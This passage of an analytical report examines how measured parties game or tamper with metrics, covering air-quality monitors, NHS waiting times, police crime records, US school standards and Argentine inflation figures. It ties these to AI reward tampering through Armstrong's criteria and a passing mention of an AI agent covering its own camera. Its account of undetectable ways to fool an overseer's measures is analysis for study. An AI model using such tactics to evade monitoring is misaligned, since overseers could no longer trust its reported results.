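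EPA officials offered a more innocent explanation, that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. This is possible, and it would mean the agencies did not intend to deceive, but the average would be just as wrong. In this report's terms, deliberately timed shutdowns are input tampering because they change which days enter the formula, much as keeping weak pupils out of an exam changes which scores are counted.

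Delhi had a similar gap in October 2025 on the night of Diwali, a festival whose fireworks fill the air with smoke. *India's capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (Dasgupta, 2025) reports that only 12 of 39 stations were working by 3 am, and that 163 hours of data were missing, compared with 34 the year before. According to NDTV, the Supreme Court heard a different count, with nine of 37 stations working. Officials dismissed the accusations of data manipulation as politically motivated. The missing hours show that the daily average was unreliable, but they don't show why the stations stopped working.

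### Water around the station

Spraying water near a monitor is the closest match to Armstrong's small dome. Sunil Dahiya, an air-pollution analyst in Delhi, told Dasgupta that the spray washes particles out of the air around the equipment. The extra moisture also makes other particles stick together, grow heavier and settle sooner. The air at the inlet then contains fewer particles, so the sampler may measure it accurately, but the air people breathe a few streets away is unchanged.

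*China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring* (Stanway) reports that China's environment ministry found officials spraying water at air-quality sampling points in the cities of Xinyu and Xinyang. The ministry held that spraying disrupted normal monitoring whether or not anyone meant to tamper and whether or not the data changed much, so it did not have to establish how much the water had cleaned the air. *Officials blasted for literally watering down bad air data* (Li, 2018) reports that the ministry also admitted existing punishments had not deterred such interference.

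The Delhi case is harder, because the city also sprays water to control dust. On 21 November 2025 Dasgupta watched a truck make repeated rounds of the college campus that houses the Jahangirpuri station, spraying around and towards the equipment. The crew said they had worked there for more than a month. Each day they sprayed about 28,000 litres in the neighbourhood over four rounds, with ten minutes of each round set aside for the campus. The government replied that sprinkling happens all over the city. After an opposition politician posted a video of two tankers spraying at another station, Anand Vihar, Newslaundry's *Delhi AQI ‘fraud’* (2025) reported wet ground there but no truck beside the monitor.

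The government's defence is a good one if every street got as much water as the campus. The station would then still represent the city, and the spraying would be an ordinary, if short-lived, way to clean the air. The relevant comparison is therefore between the water used per square metre near stations and in similar places elsewhere. The crew worked 16 hours a day and spent 40 minutes of that, or about 4 per cent, on the campus. Whether that is too much depends on how large the campus is compared with the rest of the route.

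In November 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the Delhi government to explain its monitoring equipment after hearing of reports that water near stations might alter the readings, according to The Leaflet's *Supreme Court asks Delhi government to detail AQI monitoring equipment*. A year later the opposition Aam Aadmi Party complained formally about spraying at Jahangirpuri and asked for an independent investigation, according to The Tribune's *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi, seeks independent probe*. These remain allegations by a political rival. Delhi restricts lorries and construction when its index passes set levels, so a falsely low reading can delay those measures.

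The party also objected to six new stations in green and open areas, including a forested ridge and a university campus, according to Asianet Newsable's *AAP slams BJP's 'deliberate attempt' to manipulate Delhi's AQI data*. Adding stations in cleaner places can lower the city's average without any change to the air or the existing sensors. To use invented figures, if 39 stations averaged 350 on the index and six new ones averaged 250, the city's average would fall to about 337. The new stations could be a trick, or they could correct a network that had too many stations beside busy roads. We would need to know where Delhi's people spend their time to tell which.

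### Clean on the day that counts

Many American stations sample particles only every sixth day. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a station cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it sampled daily. The EPA publishes the calendar in advance, so anyone can look up which days will count.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle as well as on the monitored day. Satellite estimates of particle levels are based on how the particles scatter and absorb sunlight, and the satellite passes over whether or not the station below is sampling. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. Little in nature or industry runs on a six-day cycle, so the monitoring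 schedule is the obvious explanation.

He found no such gap at stations that sampled every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly kept the six-day schedule but measured pollutants without a federal limit. At 490 sites where a station retired, the gap had been about 2.1 per cent. It closed afterwards because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and changed little on the others. The cities had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

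The gap was largest when a county had the most to lose from a high reading. It exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's PM2.5 had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Local governments probably contributed to the gap. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days than on other days. That difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Counties with many makers of wood products, a polluting industry that often runs below capacity, were also more likely to have large gaps.

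Every reading in this case can be accurate, and people did breathe slightly cleaner air on monitored days. The readings misled because the EPA took them to stand for the whole week. If pollution is 100 on unmonitored days and 93 on monitored ones, the station reports 93, while the true average is 98.8. More generally, if only a share *f* of the days gets cleaner and the station samples only those days,

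real improvement = *f* × reported improvement.

When *f* is one in six, five-sixths of the reported improvement is not real. The formula also applies to space, where *f* is close to 0 for Armstrong's small domes and 1 for the dome around the planet.

On the narrow definition of Goodharting, the monitored-day cutbacks are gaming, since the stations sampled when and where the EPA intended.

### From the station's street to the whole city

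A city can do the same with places, for example by banning lorries from the roads around its monitors and letting them through everywhere else. After China automated its monitoring stations, reported levels of coarser particles jumped by 35 per cent, according to *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to look for this kind of local treatment as the stations were automated. They found that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away.

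HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that the effect fades steadily with distance and approaches zero beyond about 120 kilometres, while the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant. These are the medium-sized domes that supposedly nobody would build, and they have no clear edge where the measured place stops. The bulletin also says that automation left local governments with "virtually no ability to manipulate data directly", which is too strong, since the Xi'an officials stuffed their cotton into automated equipment.

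Officials who focus on the measured place can still serve the goal. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng found that after China introduced real-time monitors, officials took more action against local firms, chose their targets better and reduced pollution overall. This need not conflict with the study by Yang and colleagues, which examined the switch to automated monitors rather than the effect of monitors on enforcement. A policy can also reduce pollution most near the stations and still reduce it somewhat elsewhere.

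Some cities seem to have been cleaning up near stations to lower the readings, because they did less of it once they found an easier way to lower them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms to keep local officials away from the equipment. Fisman and colleagues found that cities then gave more contracts for other work to the firm that ran their stations. After such a contract, reported PM2.5 fell by 6 per cent, according to the slides for *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, while satellites detected no change. Cities also then took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Satellite estimates are much less precise than station readings, and the study does not show how the readings came down. Still, if the cities had been trying to protect the people who lived near the stations, a lower reading would not have been a reason to do less.

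The far end of the range is a city whose air is cleaner throughout. Beijing's average PM2.5 for 2025 was 27.0 micrograms per cubic metre, down 11.5 per cent in a year and below 30 for the first time, according to the Beijing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau's *2025年北京市生态环境状况公报* (2026). Delhi's environment minister claimed the city's cleanest October in a decade, in Asianet Newsable's *Delhi Sees Cleanest October in Decade as Minister Slams AAP Policies* (2026). Both figures come from governments that benefit from them, and Delhi's relies on a disputed monitoring network. Figures like these could look the same whether the whole city became cleaner or only the air around its monitoring stations did.

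### How narrow is narrow?

| What happened | Air that got cleaner | Accurate at the inlet? | Representative? | Goal served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton in the sampler | None | No | No | No |
| Monitor off on bad days | None | Yes, when it is on | No | No |
| Water around the station | A small patch | Perhaps | Only if other streets get as much | Barely |
| Cutbacks on monitored days | The whole area, one day in six | Yes | No | A little |
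| Enforcement near stations | Most near the station, less farther away | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Cleaner city | All of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong's criterion gives firm answers for the cases at the top and bottom of the table. For the cases in between, "narrow" has no natural threshold, and it isn't clear what to measure. The monitored-day cutbacks were wide in space, since they covered whole counties, but narrow in time, since they happened one day in six. Using the share *f* would put space and time on one scale, but an overseer still wouldn't know whether tampering ends at a tenth, a half or nine-tenths.

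A low share can also make an honest council look guilty. Suppose a town has 20 equally busy streets and a single monitor, on the dirtiest street, where pollution is 40. Pollution on every other street is 20. The council bans lorries from the dirtiest street because it has a school, and pollution there falls to 32. The monitor records a fall of 8, but the town's average falls by only 0.4, from 21 to 20.6. The town-wide improvement is a twentieth of the recorded one, a lower share than one in six, even though the council started with the worst street, as most people would want.

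If the ministry had paid for a monitor on every street, the same council ban would have produced a reported fall of 0.4, all of it real. The share *f* therefore depends as much on how thinly the overseer samples as on what the measured party does.

One could instead ask whether the treatment follows the monitor, so that the council would have banned lorries on another street if the monitor had stood there. Zou's retired stations come close to this test, because the cutbacks stopped when the measuring did. But monitors are supposed to draw officials' attention to dirty air, and the enforcement that Axbard and Deng studied also followed the monitors. If a clean-up follows the monitor, that shows what prompted it, but not that it was fake.

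Although a few dozen questions are a very narrow sample of mathematics, Armstrong does not count teaching to the test as tampering, because drilling is a normal thing for teachers to do. By the same reasoning, a city that times its pollution warnings to monitored days would not be tampering, since cities issue such warnings anyway. Neither would the operators of the water trucks in Delhi, where sprinkling is routine. But an ordinary action misleads in the same way as an extraordinary one when it is concentrated on the sample.

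His point about purpose is stronger. If the goal is clean air outside the school, the lorry ban does what the goal requires, and the monitor is in the right place. If the goal is clean air across the town, the ban helps only a little, and the monitor's readings overstate the improvement. An overseer who has never said which goal the monitor serves has little basis for accusing the council of gaming it.

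Lawmakers have so far found it easier to protect the monitoring equipment than to define the area its readings represent. China's *生态环境监测条例* (2025), a State Council regulation on environmental monitoring in force since January 2026, sets a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan for interfering with the normal operation of an air-quality station. Officials who falsify public monitoring data, or hint that others should, face disciplinary action. Spraying water on a station's inlet is plainly interference, but the regulation doesn't specify how far from the station spraying must be to count as street cleaning.

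## Whether the record is true: reporting by the people being measured

A monitoring station takes its own readings, so officials who want a lower figure have to interfere with the station or the air around it. Hospitals and police forces mostly write their own records, so someone there who wants a better figure can enter a false one. This suggests whether the record is true as a third criterion. A gamed metric is still a true reading of what it literally measures, while a tampered one is not.

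In the 1990s, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had a target of five minutes for the first wait in the emergency department. Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, report that some departments employed "hello nurses" to make sure they met it. Suppose a patient arrives at 10.00, a hello nurse greets her at 10.03, and she then waits three hours for treatment. The hospital is Goodharting, because the recorded time of 10.03 is true but we learn almost nothing about her care from it. If nobody comes until 10.20 and a clerk types 10.03 anyway, the record is false and the hospital is tampering with the input.

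The criterion looks easier to apply than the other two because an inspector only has to compare the entry with the event. The inspector doesn't have to decide where the instrument begins, or how much of the world has to change before an improvement counts. The criterion can also be used to classify the case of the patient who sat in an ambulance from 10.00 to 10.45. If the form asks when she came through the door, 10.45 is the true answer, so keeping her outside was gaming.

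### Altering behaviour and altering reports

Writers on public administration used a version of this criterion well before AI researchers had a word for tampering. Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, lists eight ways in which published figures can do harm, and the difference between two of them roughly matches the criterion. *Gaming* is altering behaviour to gain a strategic advantage, while *misrepresentation* is altering the reports so that reported behaviour differs from actual behaviour.

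Smith then divides misrepresentation into fraud and creative reporting, which is possible when staff have some discretion over how to record an event. Staff can commit fraud without any such discretion, by recording something that did not happen, and Smith thought this a particular danger where outside auditors could check little. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Performance reporting* page lists the deliberate falsification of emergency waiting times as a type of fraud.

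Smith uses "gaming" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. The standard example is the Soviet factory manager who held back output because this year's result would set next year's target. That manager keeps the metric down, at least for now, so this isn't Goodharting as defined earlier. Most Goodharting falls under other headings in his list, such as *measure fixation*, which means pursuing the reported number instead of the objective behind it.

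Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, use "gaming" much more broadly. They define it as "reactive subversion", which includes meeting a target without serving its purpose and letting performance decline where no target applies. They also describe a "strategic manipulation of data", in which they group exploiting ambiguous definitions with outright fabrication.

| What the measured party does | Smith | Bevan and Hood | Goodharting or tampering? |
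|---|---|---|---|
| Greets patients on time, then leaves them waiting | Measure fixation | Gaming | Goodharting |
| Holds back to keep next year's target low | Gaming | Gaming | Neither, since the score does not rise |
| Picks the more flattering of two permitted codes | Misrepresentation (creative reporting) | Manipulation of data | Disputed |
| Invents a time | Misrepresentation (fraud) | Manipulation of data | Input tampering |

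The third row causes most of the trouble. Goddard and her colleagues held 41 interviews in and around eight hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, and heard many examples of this kind of reporting. Some trusts were under pressure to carry out fewer D&Cs, a minor operation on the womb. The official returns counted only the first procedure on a patient's record, so staff entered the D&C second. The record correctly listed both procedures, but the reported D&C rate came out lower. Other staff left out clinics where the consultant had been ill or called away, which helped the trust meet a 30-minute limit on outpatient waits.

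Most interviewees said they were "massaging" the data, not misrepresenting it, and were only showing themselves in the "best possible light". This distinction is real, because someone who reorders two true codes hasn't lied about any patient.

People sometimes falsify records for reasons unrelated to the score. One medical director admitted shocking his junior colleagues by suggesting that they invent the figures for a return on patients' complaints to save five hours. The return required a different classification from the one the hospital already used, and he saw no point in doing the work twice. His figures would have been false, but he wasn't trying to make them flattering. So falsity may be necessary for tampering, but it can't be sufficient.

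### Ambulances and emergency departments

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published a yearly "star rating" for each NHS organisation, and managers of organisations with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before the ratings, some services managed only 40 per cent. By the end of 2002–03, the first year this was a key target for the ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70 per cent.

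Some of this improvement existed only in the records. Bevan and Hood cite an official inquiry which found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If a service records times honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response times lengthen. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that someone had recorded calls that took between eight and nine minutes as taking less than eight.

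An altered time is false however the rules are read, but the rules were also ambiguous about when the clock started. Suppose an operator answers a call at 12.00, has the address and the nature of the emergency 90 seconds later, and the ambulance arrives at 12.09. The response took nine minutes from when the operator answered and seven and a half from when the operator had those details. Both figures are accurate, but only the second meets the target. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from less than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Differences between areas in how ill callers were are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

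Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Officially, 96 per cent were dealt with in time in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients may misremember, and those with a grievance may be keener to answer a survey. They may also count from the moment they reached the hospital, in which case both figures could be accurate. The same inquiry documented hospitals that kept patients queuing in ambulances, as in the earlier invented example, until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

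Bevan and Hood also report several tactics that leave the record entirely true. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the figures were being collected, much like the American counties that had cleaner air on monitored days. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed. Some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds, so whether their record is true depends on the definition of a bed.

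The worst case involved no false entries. A major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result. The criterion sorts failures by kind, not severity, so an overseer who finds that the figures are true cannot conclude that the failure is minor.

Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations in the studies they quote practised gaming, but they define gaming broadly. The upper figure matches the third of ambulance trusts with corrected times. The lower one seems to be the three trusts out of 41 where auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists. Both are rates of false reporting, so one can infer little from the estimate about how many hospitals were Goodharting in the narrow sense. Nobody had audited the figures systematically,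 and without such an audit, an overseer who sees only that a target has been met cannot tell real success from the various ways of faking it.

### Missing crimes and deleted patients

A count can also be wrong because entries are missing, even if every entry in it is true. For example, the monitors that shut off on bad days left those days out of the record.

The largest documented case is probably police-recorded crime in England and Wales. In 2013 and 2014, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) examined all 43 police forces to check how reliable their crime figures were. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* found that 81 per cent of a sample of more than 8,000 reports of crime had led to a crime record, although the national rules required a record for every one.

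HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) applies an under-recording rate of 19 per cent to the national total and concludes that the police were failing to record over 800,000 reported crimes a year. The rate was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

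Inspectors agreed with the classification in 96 per cent of the crime records they reviewed. A check of the files alone would therefore have made police recording look very accurate, even though about one reported crime in five was missing from the files.

The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation, which would count as tampering, and found relatively little. Officers and staff made many allegations in the inspectors' online survey, but nobody provided firm evidence. The inspectors blamed the failures mainly on weak leadership and supervision and on officers not knowing the rules. Some forces, however, accepted that pressure to perform had distorted their recording in the past. Police representatives said that things had improved since the inspection, according to the BBC's *Police fail to record one in five of all crimes*.

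The fact that these errors all made crime look lower does not show that they were deliberate, because the search for missing crimes and the review of cancelled crimes could find errors only in that direction. The check on classification could have found errors in either direction, and it found few of any kind. The inspection therefore shows that the count was false, but not why. HMIC itself described the exercise as an inspection of the integrity of the data, not the integrity of the police.

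Waiting lists can have the reverse problem too, because they can include names that shouldn't be there as well as leave names out. NHS hospitals *validate* their lists by checking whether the people on them are still waiting. Some have died, moved away, had the operation elsewhere or changed their minds, and others appear twice. Removing these names makes the list more accurate, but it also makes the list shorter without anyone having been treated, so people still argue over whether validation corrects the figure or makes it look better than it should.

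Bevan and Hood cite a 2001 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, on an earlier scandal in which nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists. The adjustments affected nearly 6,000 patient records, and at three of the trusts they went on for about three years or more. Some were made by junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure, while others looked like deliberate manipulation. Four of the trusts found the problem themselves, and the other five cases came out only after outside pressure.

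Checking each deletion would catch the wrongful ones, but a list can become misleading even if every deletion is right. In an invented example, a hospital reports 1,000 people waiting, including 75 who should not be on the list. Another 75 people who need an operation are missing, because the hospital keeps them on a "pending list", a waiting list for the waiting list of the kind that Goddard and colleagues came across. The two errors cancel out, so the total is correct. The hospital then correctly removes the 75 names that should not be there and reports 925, although 1,000 people are still waiting.

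The managers could fairly say they were right to delete the names, but they were wrong to look for only one kind of error. An inspector who checks the deletions will never see this, because the deletions don't show that nobody searched for other kinds.

Some deletions from a waiting list are debatable. A patient who doesn't answer a letter asking whether she still wants her operation may have recovered, or she may have moved house and still be in pain. One hospital might remove her after one letter, while another might try three times and then telephone. Both can say they followed a procedure, but they will report different lists.

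### The assaults of Washington, D.C.

The dispute in Washington, D.C., is mostly about how crimes are classified. President Trump took temporary control of the city's Metropolitan Police Department in August 2025 and alleged that officials had manipulated crime statistics to make the city look safer. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee opened an investigation the same month. Its announcement, *Oversight Committee Launches Investigation into Allegations of Manipulated and Inaccurate Crime Data* (2025), cites whistleblower disclosures and a recent settlement over claims that senior officials had falsified the figures.

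The department's public crime figures cover nine categories of offence, among them assault with a dangerous weapon. They leave out some less serious categories, such as felony assault and endangerment with a firearm. If an officer files an assault under one of these, the report stays in the system but doesn't count in the figures that most people see. The committee's Republicans accused the department of using the lesser categories to keep offences out of those figures.

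Several investigations followed. In December 2025 Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for Washington, announced that her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. According to Fox News, she said officers had misclassified a significant number of reports, which made crime look "artificially lower", but that the conduct did not amount to a crime. The House Oversight Committee's staff found that the police chief, Pamela Smith, "pressured and at times directed commanders to manipulate crime data" (House Oversight Committee, 2026).

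House Oversight Democrats read the evidence differently in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). They say that the eight current and former commanders whom the committee interviewed denied any instruction to manipulate data. They also cite a leaked draft of the US Attorney's findings, in which investigators identified only ten aggravated assaults that officers should have recorded as assaults with a dangerous weapon. The investigators also found six cases wrongly filed as endangerment with a firearm, but none of those were assaults with a dangerous weapon either. This doesn't quite contradict Pirro, because officers could have misclassified many other reports in other ways. Both reports are partisan, and the committee had not released the full interviews when the Democrats published theirs.

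The police department's own internal affairs investigation ended in the spring of 2026 with a 554-page report. The department has not published it, but NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* describes a copy. The investigators accuse several officials of pressing officers to classify violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. These remain accusations until the disciplinary cases end. The investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, and she has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. The department proposed to fire 13 officials. It had also put 13 officers on leave, of whom 11 were still on leave in July 2026 and two had left, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal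 controls* (2026).

That month the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, which the mayor had asked for a less partisan view, published *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). According to the report, the department closed its independent unit for checking the accuracy of crime reports in 2013 and never replaced it. The records system also lacked basic controls over who could change a crime report. The department accepted all five recommendations but refused to let its new reviewers examine how emergency call handlers first classify a call. The inspector general's investigation was the most neutral of those conducted, but it did not test whether the crime figures were accurate, which was the main question.

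The commanders' best argument is that they need accurate figures themselves. One told the committee that if he hid crime in his district, the chief would send his officers somewhere else. The same restraint applies to an AI agent that covers its own camera, but it is probably weak in Washington. The commanders receive internal reports with the location and details of each incident, so they would still know about an assault even if the public count listed it in a lesser category.

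They also reasonably pointed out that classifications change for good reasons. Witnesses lie or retract their stories, and a street camera may show that the victim's first account was wrong. A downgrade by itself is therefore not evidence of anything. However, the one-sided search in the hospital example can happen here too. If supervisors recheck every assault with a dangerous weapon but few of the lesser assaults, they will catch more errors that inflate the public figure than errors that deflate it. The inspector general notes that some offences, such as homicides and sexual assaults, routinely get an additional review. This is a sensible use of detectives' time, but it may still bias the count.

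An event can also have more than one correct classification. An assault with pepper spray may be a simple assault under the D.C. Code but an aggravated assault under the FBI's rules. The city's count of homicides in 2025 was 126 and the FBI system's count was 116, and the inspector general considers each correct under its own method. An inspector can handle such differences by asking which set of rules applies and checking the entry against it. Checking is harder when a single set of rules allows two answers.

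### A hundred borderline offences

Suppose a city has 150 clearly serious assaults in a month and another 100 on the borderline. In one borderline case a man threw a bottle that missed, and in another a woman swung a heavy bag. Under the rules, an assault is serious if the attacker used a dangerous object. The officer decides whether a bottle or a bag was dangerous, so either classification is permissible in all 100 cases.

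Officers with nothing at stake split the borderline cases evenly, recording 50 as serious and 50 as minor. The city reports 150 + 50 = 200 serious assaults. Then the chief starts berating commanders whose figures rise. Nobody orders officers to change how they classify assaults, but they begin to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour, recording 80 as minor and 20 as serious. The city now reports 150 + 20 = 170 serious assaults, a fall of 15 per cent, although the assaults themselves are the same.

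An inspector who checks the 80 minor entries one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the rules allowed each of them. Even if the pressure moved 30 cases from serious to minor and none the other way, a neutral officer would still have recorded the other 50 as minor, so an entry picked at random is more likely than not to be one of those 50.

Looking at individual officers doesn't help much either. If 20 officers handled five borderline cases each, and each classed four as minor, none would stand out, because an officer who decided by tossing a coin would class at least four of five as minor about 19 per cent of the time. But across the city's 100 cases, the chance that coin tosses would class 80 or more as minor is less than one in a billion. The overall pattern is plainly biased, even though no entry is false and each officer acted as a fair-minded colleague might have.

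The criterion is whether 170 is a true reading of what the metric literally measures. The rules permit any total from 150 to 250, depending on how officers use their discretion, so both 170 and 200 are allowed. The city has therefore not tampered by this literal test. It hasn't obviously gamed the metric either, because neither policing nor crime has changed. Accountants face much the same difficulty with aggressive accounting, in which a company takes the flattering option wherever the rules allow a choice.

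Smith would call this creative reporting and group it with fraud under misrepresentation. That classification seems better, but it needs a standard other than literal truth. One could define the true figure as what neutral officers would have recorded, which makes 170 wrong by 30. That definition brings back the causal criterion, under which the city's gain was input tampering because it disappears once officers return to the recording habits the overseer intended.

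It works in the example because the neutral split is given. A real overseer would have to estimate that split, and past records are an uncertain guide because last year's officers may have leaned the other way, or this year's borderline cases may really be milder, with more bags and fewer bottles. A city where honest officers classed 80 of 100 such cases as minor would report the same 170. HMIC accepts that there will always be "rational and defensible differences in professional judgment" about how to classify an offence.

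The overseer can remove the discretion instead. HMIC wanted the police to record a crime at the first contact in nearly all cases and to presume that the victim is telling the truth, which settles many doubtful cases before an officer can weigh them. A similar rule for the invented city might require officers to class every doubtful assault as serious. Each of the 80 minor entries would then be false, and the criterion would work again. But the overseer's own rule would also raise the city's reported total from 170 to 250, with no more assaults than before.

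## Who may change the measure: revision, capture and choice of judge

If an overseer tells officers to class every doubtful assault as serious, the invented city's count rises from 170 to 250 overnight, but few people would call that tampering. Measures have to change. For example, examiners lower the pass mark when a paper is harder than last year's, so that the same understanding still earns a pass. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods, which becomes outdated as households change what they buy. According to Río Negro's *El Indec cambiará su forma de medir a partir de enero*, Argentina's basket comes from a household survey of 2004–05, long before anyone there paid for streamed films.

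A change to the measurement process is therefore not tampering in itself. The obvious fourth criterion is authority, meaning that a change is legitimate if whoever made it was entitled to. A ministry that raises its own waiting limit from four hours to six is revising its target, but a hospital clerk who makes the same edit in the ministry's software is tampering, even though the resulting formula is identical. This criterion is easy to apply if someone has written down who may change what.

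Asking whether someone had the right to change a measure is too weak a test when that person gains from the result. In the four cases below, the people who changed the measure, or punished the person in charge of it, all had at least an arguable right to do so.

### Fifty definitions of proficiency

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required American states to make every pupil "proficient" in reading and mathematics by 2014. The federal government was the overseer, and the states and their schools were the measured parties. A school that fell short for several years had to offer tutoring and could eventually face complete reorganisation. But Congress let each state define "proficient" and, as Education Week (2002) reported, gave the federal Department of Education no power to punish a state for setting a low standard.

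In Louisiana, 5 per cent of eighth-graders had reached the state's own "proficient" level or better in mathematics, and another 37 per cent had reached "basic". The state decided to count "basic" as proficient under the federal law, which raised the share of students counted as proficient from 5 per cent to 42. An official explained that renaming the basic level would have looked like "dumbing down the standards", so the state kept the name "basic" and renamed its old proficient level "mastery".

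Michigan changed a later step, the share of pupils who had to pass before a school counted as making adequate progress. The state had set some of the highest standards in the country, and 1,513 of its schools were labelled "needing improvement", more than in any other state, according to Dillon (2003), in *States Cut Test Standards to Avoid Sanctions*. Officials lowered the required share, from 75 to 42 per cent for high-school English, and the number of labelled schools fell to 216. After pupils did badly in a trial of a new test, Texas required third-graders to answer 20 of 36 reading questions correctly instead of 24.

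These states had a reasonable defence. Louisiana had modelled its levels on a demanding national test, so its "basic" level was harder to reach than the name suggests. Texas was replacing a test that critics thought too easy. The law also put states with high standards at a disadvantage, since a state that had set a low bar from the start had fewer failing schools. Arizona's schools superintendent, Tom Horne, said "We didn't game anything" in a press report that the blog Texas Ed Equity (2007) reposted. A task force had recommended Arizona's lower passing scores, and state officials noted that the federal government had approved such changes.

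In *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009) worked out what score on a common national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), corresponded to each state's definition of proficient in 2005 and again in 2007. Among states that had substantially changed their own tests, the standard fell significantly in 26 comparisons and rose in 12. All seven significant changes in eighth-grade reading were downward, while fourth-grade reading had four in each direction. They drew no conclusion about motive. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, objected that such a mapping misleads if the two tests measure different things, as Viadero (2009) reports in *NCES Finds States Lowered ‘Proficiency’ Bar*. California kept its strict definition despite projections that nearly all its schools would miss the deadline, according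 to the Los Angeles Times' *State Keeps Education Standards*.

Under the authority criterion, none of these states tampered with the measure, because Congress had let them set the standards they were measured against. That is correct as a finding about the states' rights, but a parent in Louisiana who saw 42 per cent still couldn't tell from it whether teaching had improved.

### A government that measures itself

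When a government publishes figures on its own performance, the public is the overseer and uses them to judge it. In 2007 Argentina's government removed senior staff from the national statistics institute, INDEC, and the official inflation figures became suspiciously low. INDEC put consumer price inflation at 5 per cent for the first eight months of that year, while its independent provincial offices suggested a figure closer to 15 per cent, according to MercoPress (2007). Wages and payments on some government bonds followed the index, so a low figure saved the government money and also spared it embarrassment.

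Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, built a second measure of inflation from prices on the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his index closely followed official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina it rose nearly three times as fast as the official index, at over 20 per cent a year against an official rate of 8 per cent. The other four countries make this result convincing because they show that supermarket websites don't generally exaggerate inflation. The gap doesn't show whether officials altered the prices, the formula or both.

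The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members must supply accurate data, censured Argentina in February 2013. The economy minister called this a "double standard", and his ministry said that many countries had changed how they measured prices, the Bangkok Post reported. Many had, but Argentina had also fined and pressured economists who published rival estimates. GlobalCapital's *Wrong number* reports that one consultancy stopped publishing, citing "unjust persecution", and that the government accused such firms of profiting from their own indexes. An office that has only changed its method has no need to suppress rival estimates. The manipulation ended when a new government took office in December 2015, and the IMF (2016) lifted the censure the following November.

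A decade later, another Argentine government came under suspicion for refusing to change the index. INDEC had prepared a new basket based on a 2017–18 survey and had announced months earlier that it would first use it on 10 February 2026. INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change "until the disinflation process is consolidated" (MercoPress, 2026).

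The new basket gives more weight to services such as electricity and transport, whose prices rose sharply as President Javier Milei cut subsidies. The consultancy Equilibra estimated that the new basket would have raised cumulative inflation under Milei from 259 to 270 per cent and lowered it under his predecessor from 931 to 891 per cent, according to Elonce's *Cómo será la nueva medición con mayor incidencia de tarifas*. Keeping the old basket therefore makes Milei's record look better and his predecessor's look worse. In October 2026 the official monthly rate was 2.2 per cent and would have been 2.4 with the new basket, according to Perfil's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%, pero con la nueva medición* (2026). If those rates held for a year, the index, which pensions follow, would rise 29.8 per cent with the old basket and 32.9 per cent with the new one.

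According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*, Caputo said the change would make almost no difference and that making it now could have led to talk of manipulation. Argentina's history makes that worry understandable, but people are unlikely to suspect a government of rigging an index to make its own record look worse. The American Statistical Association called the delay interference in its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026).

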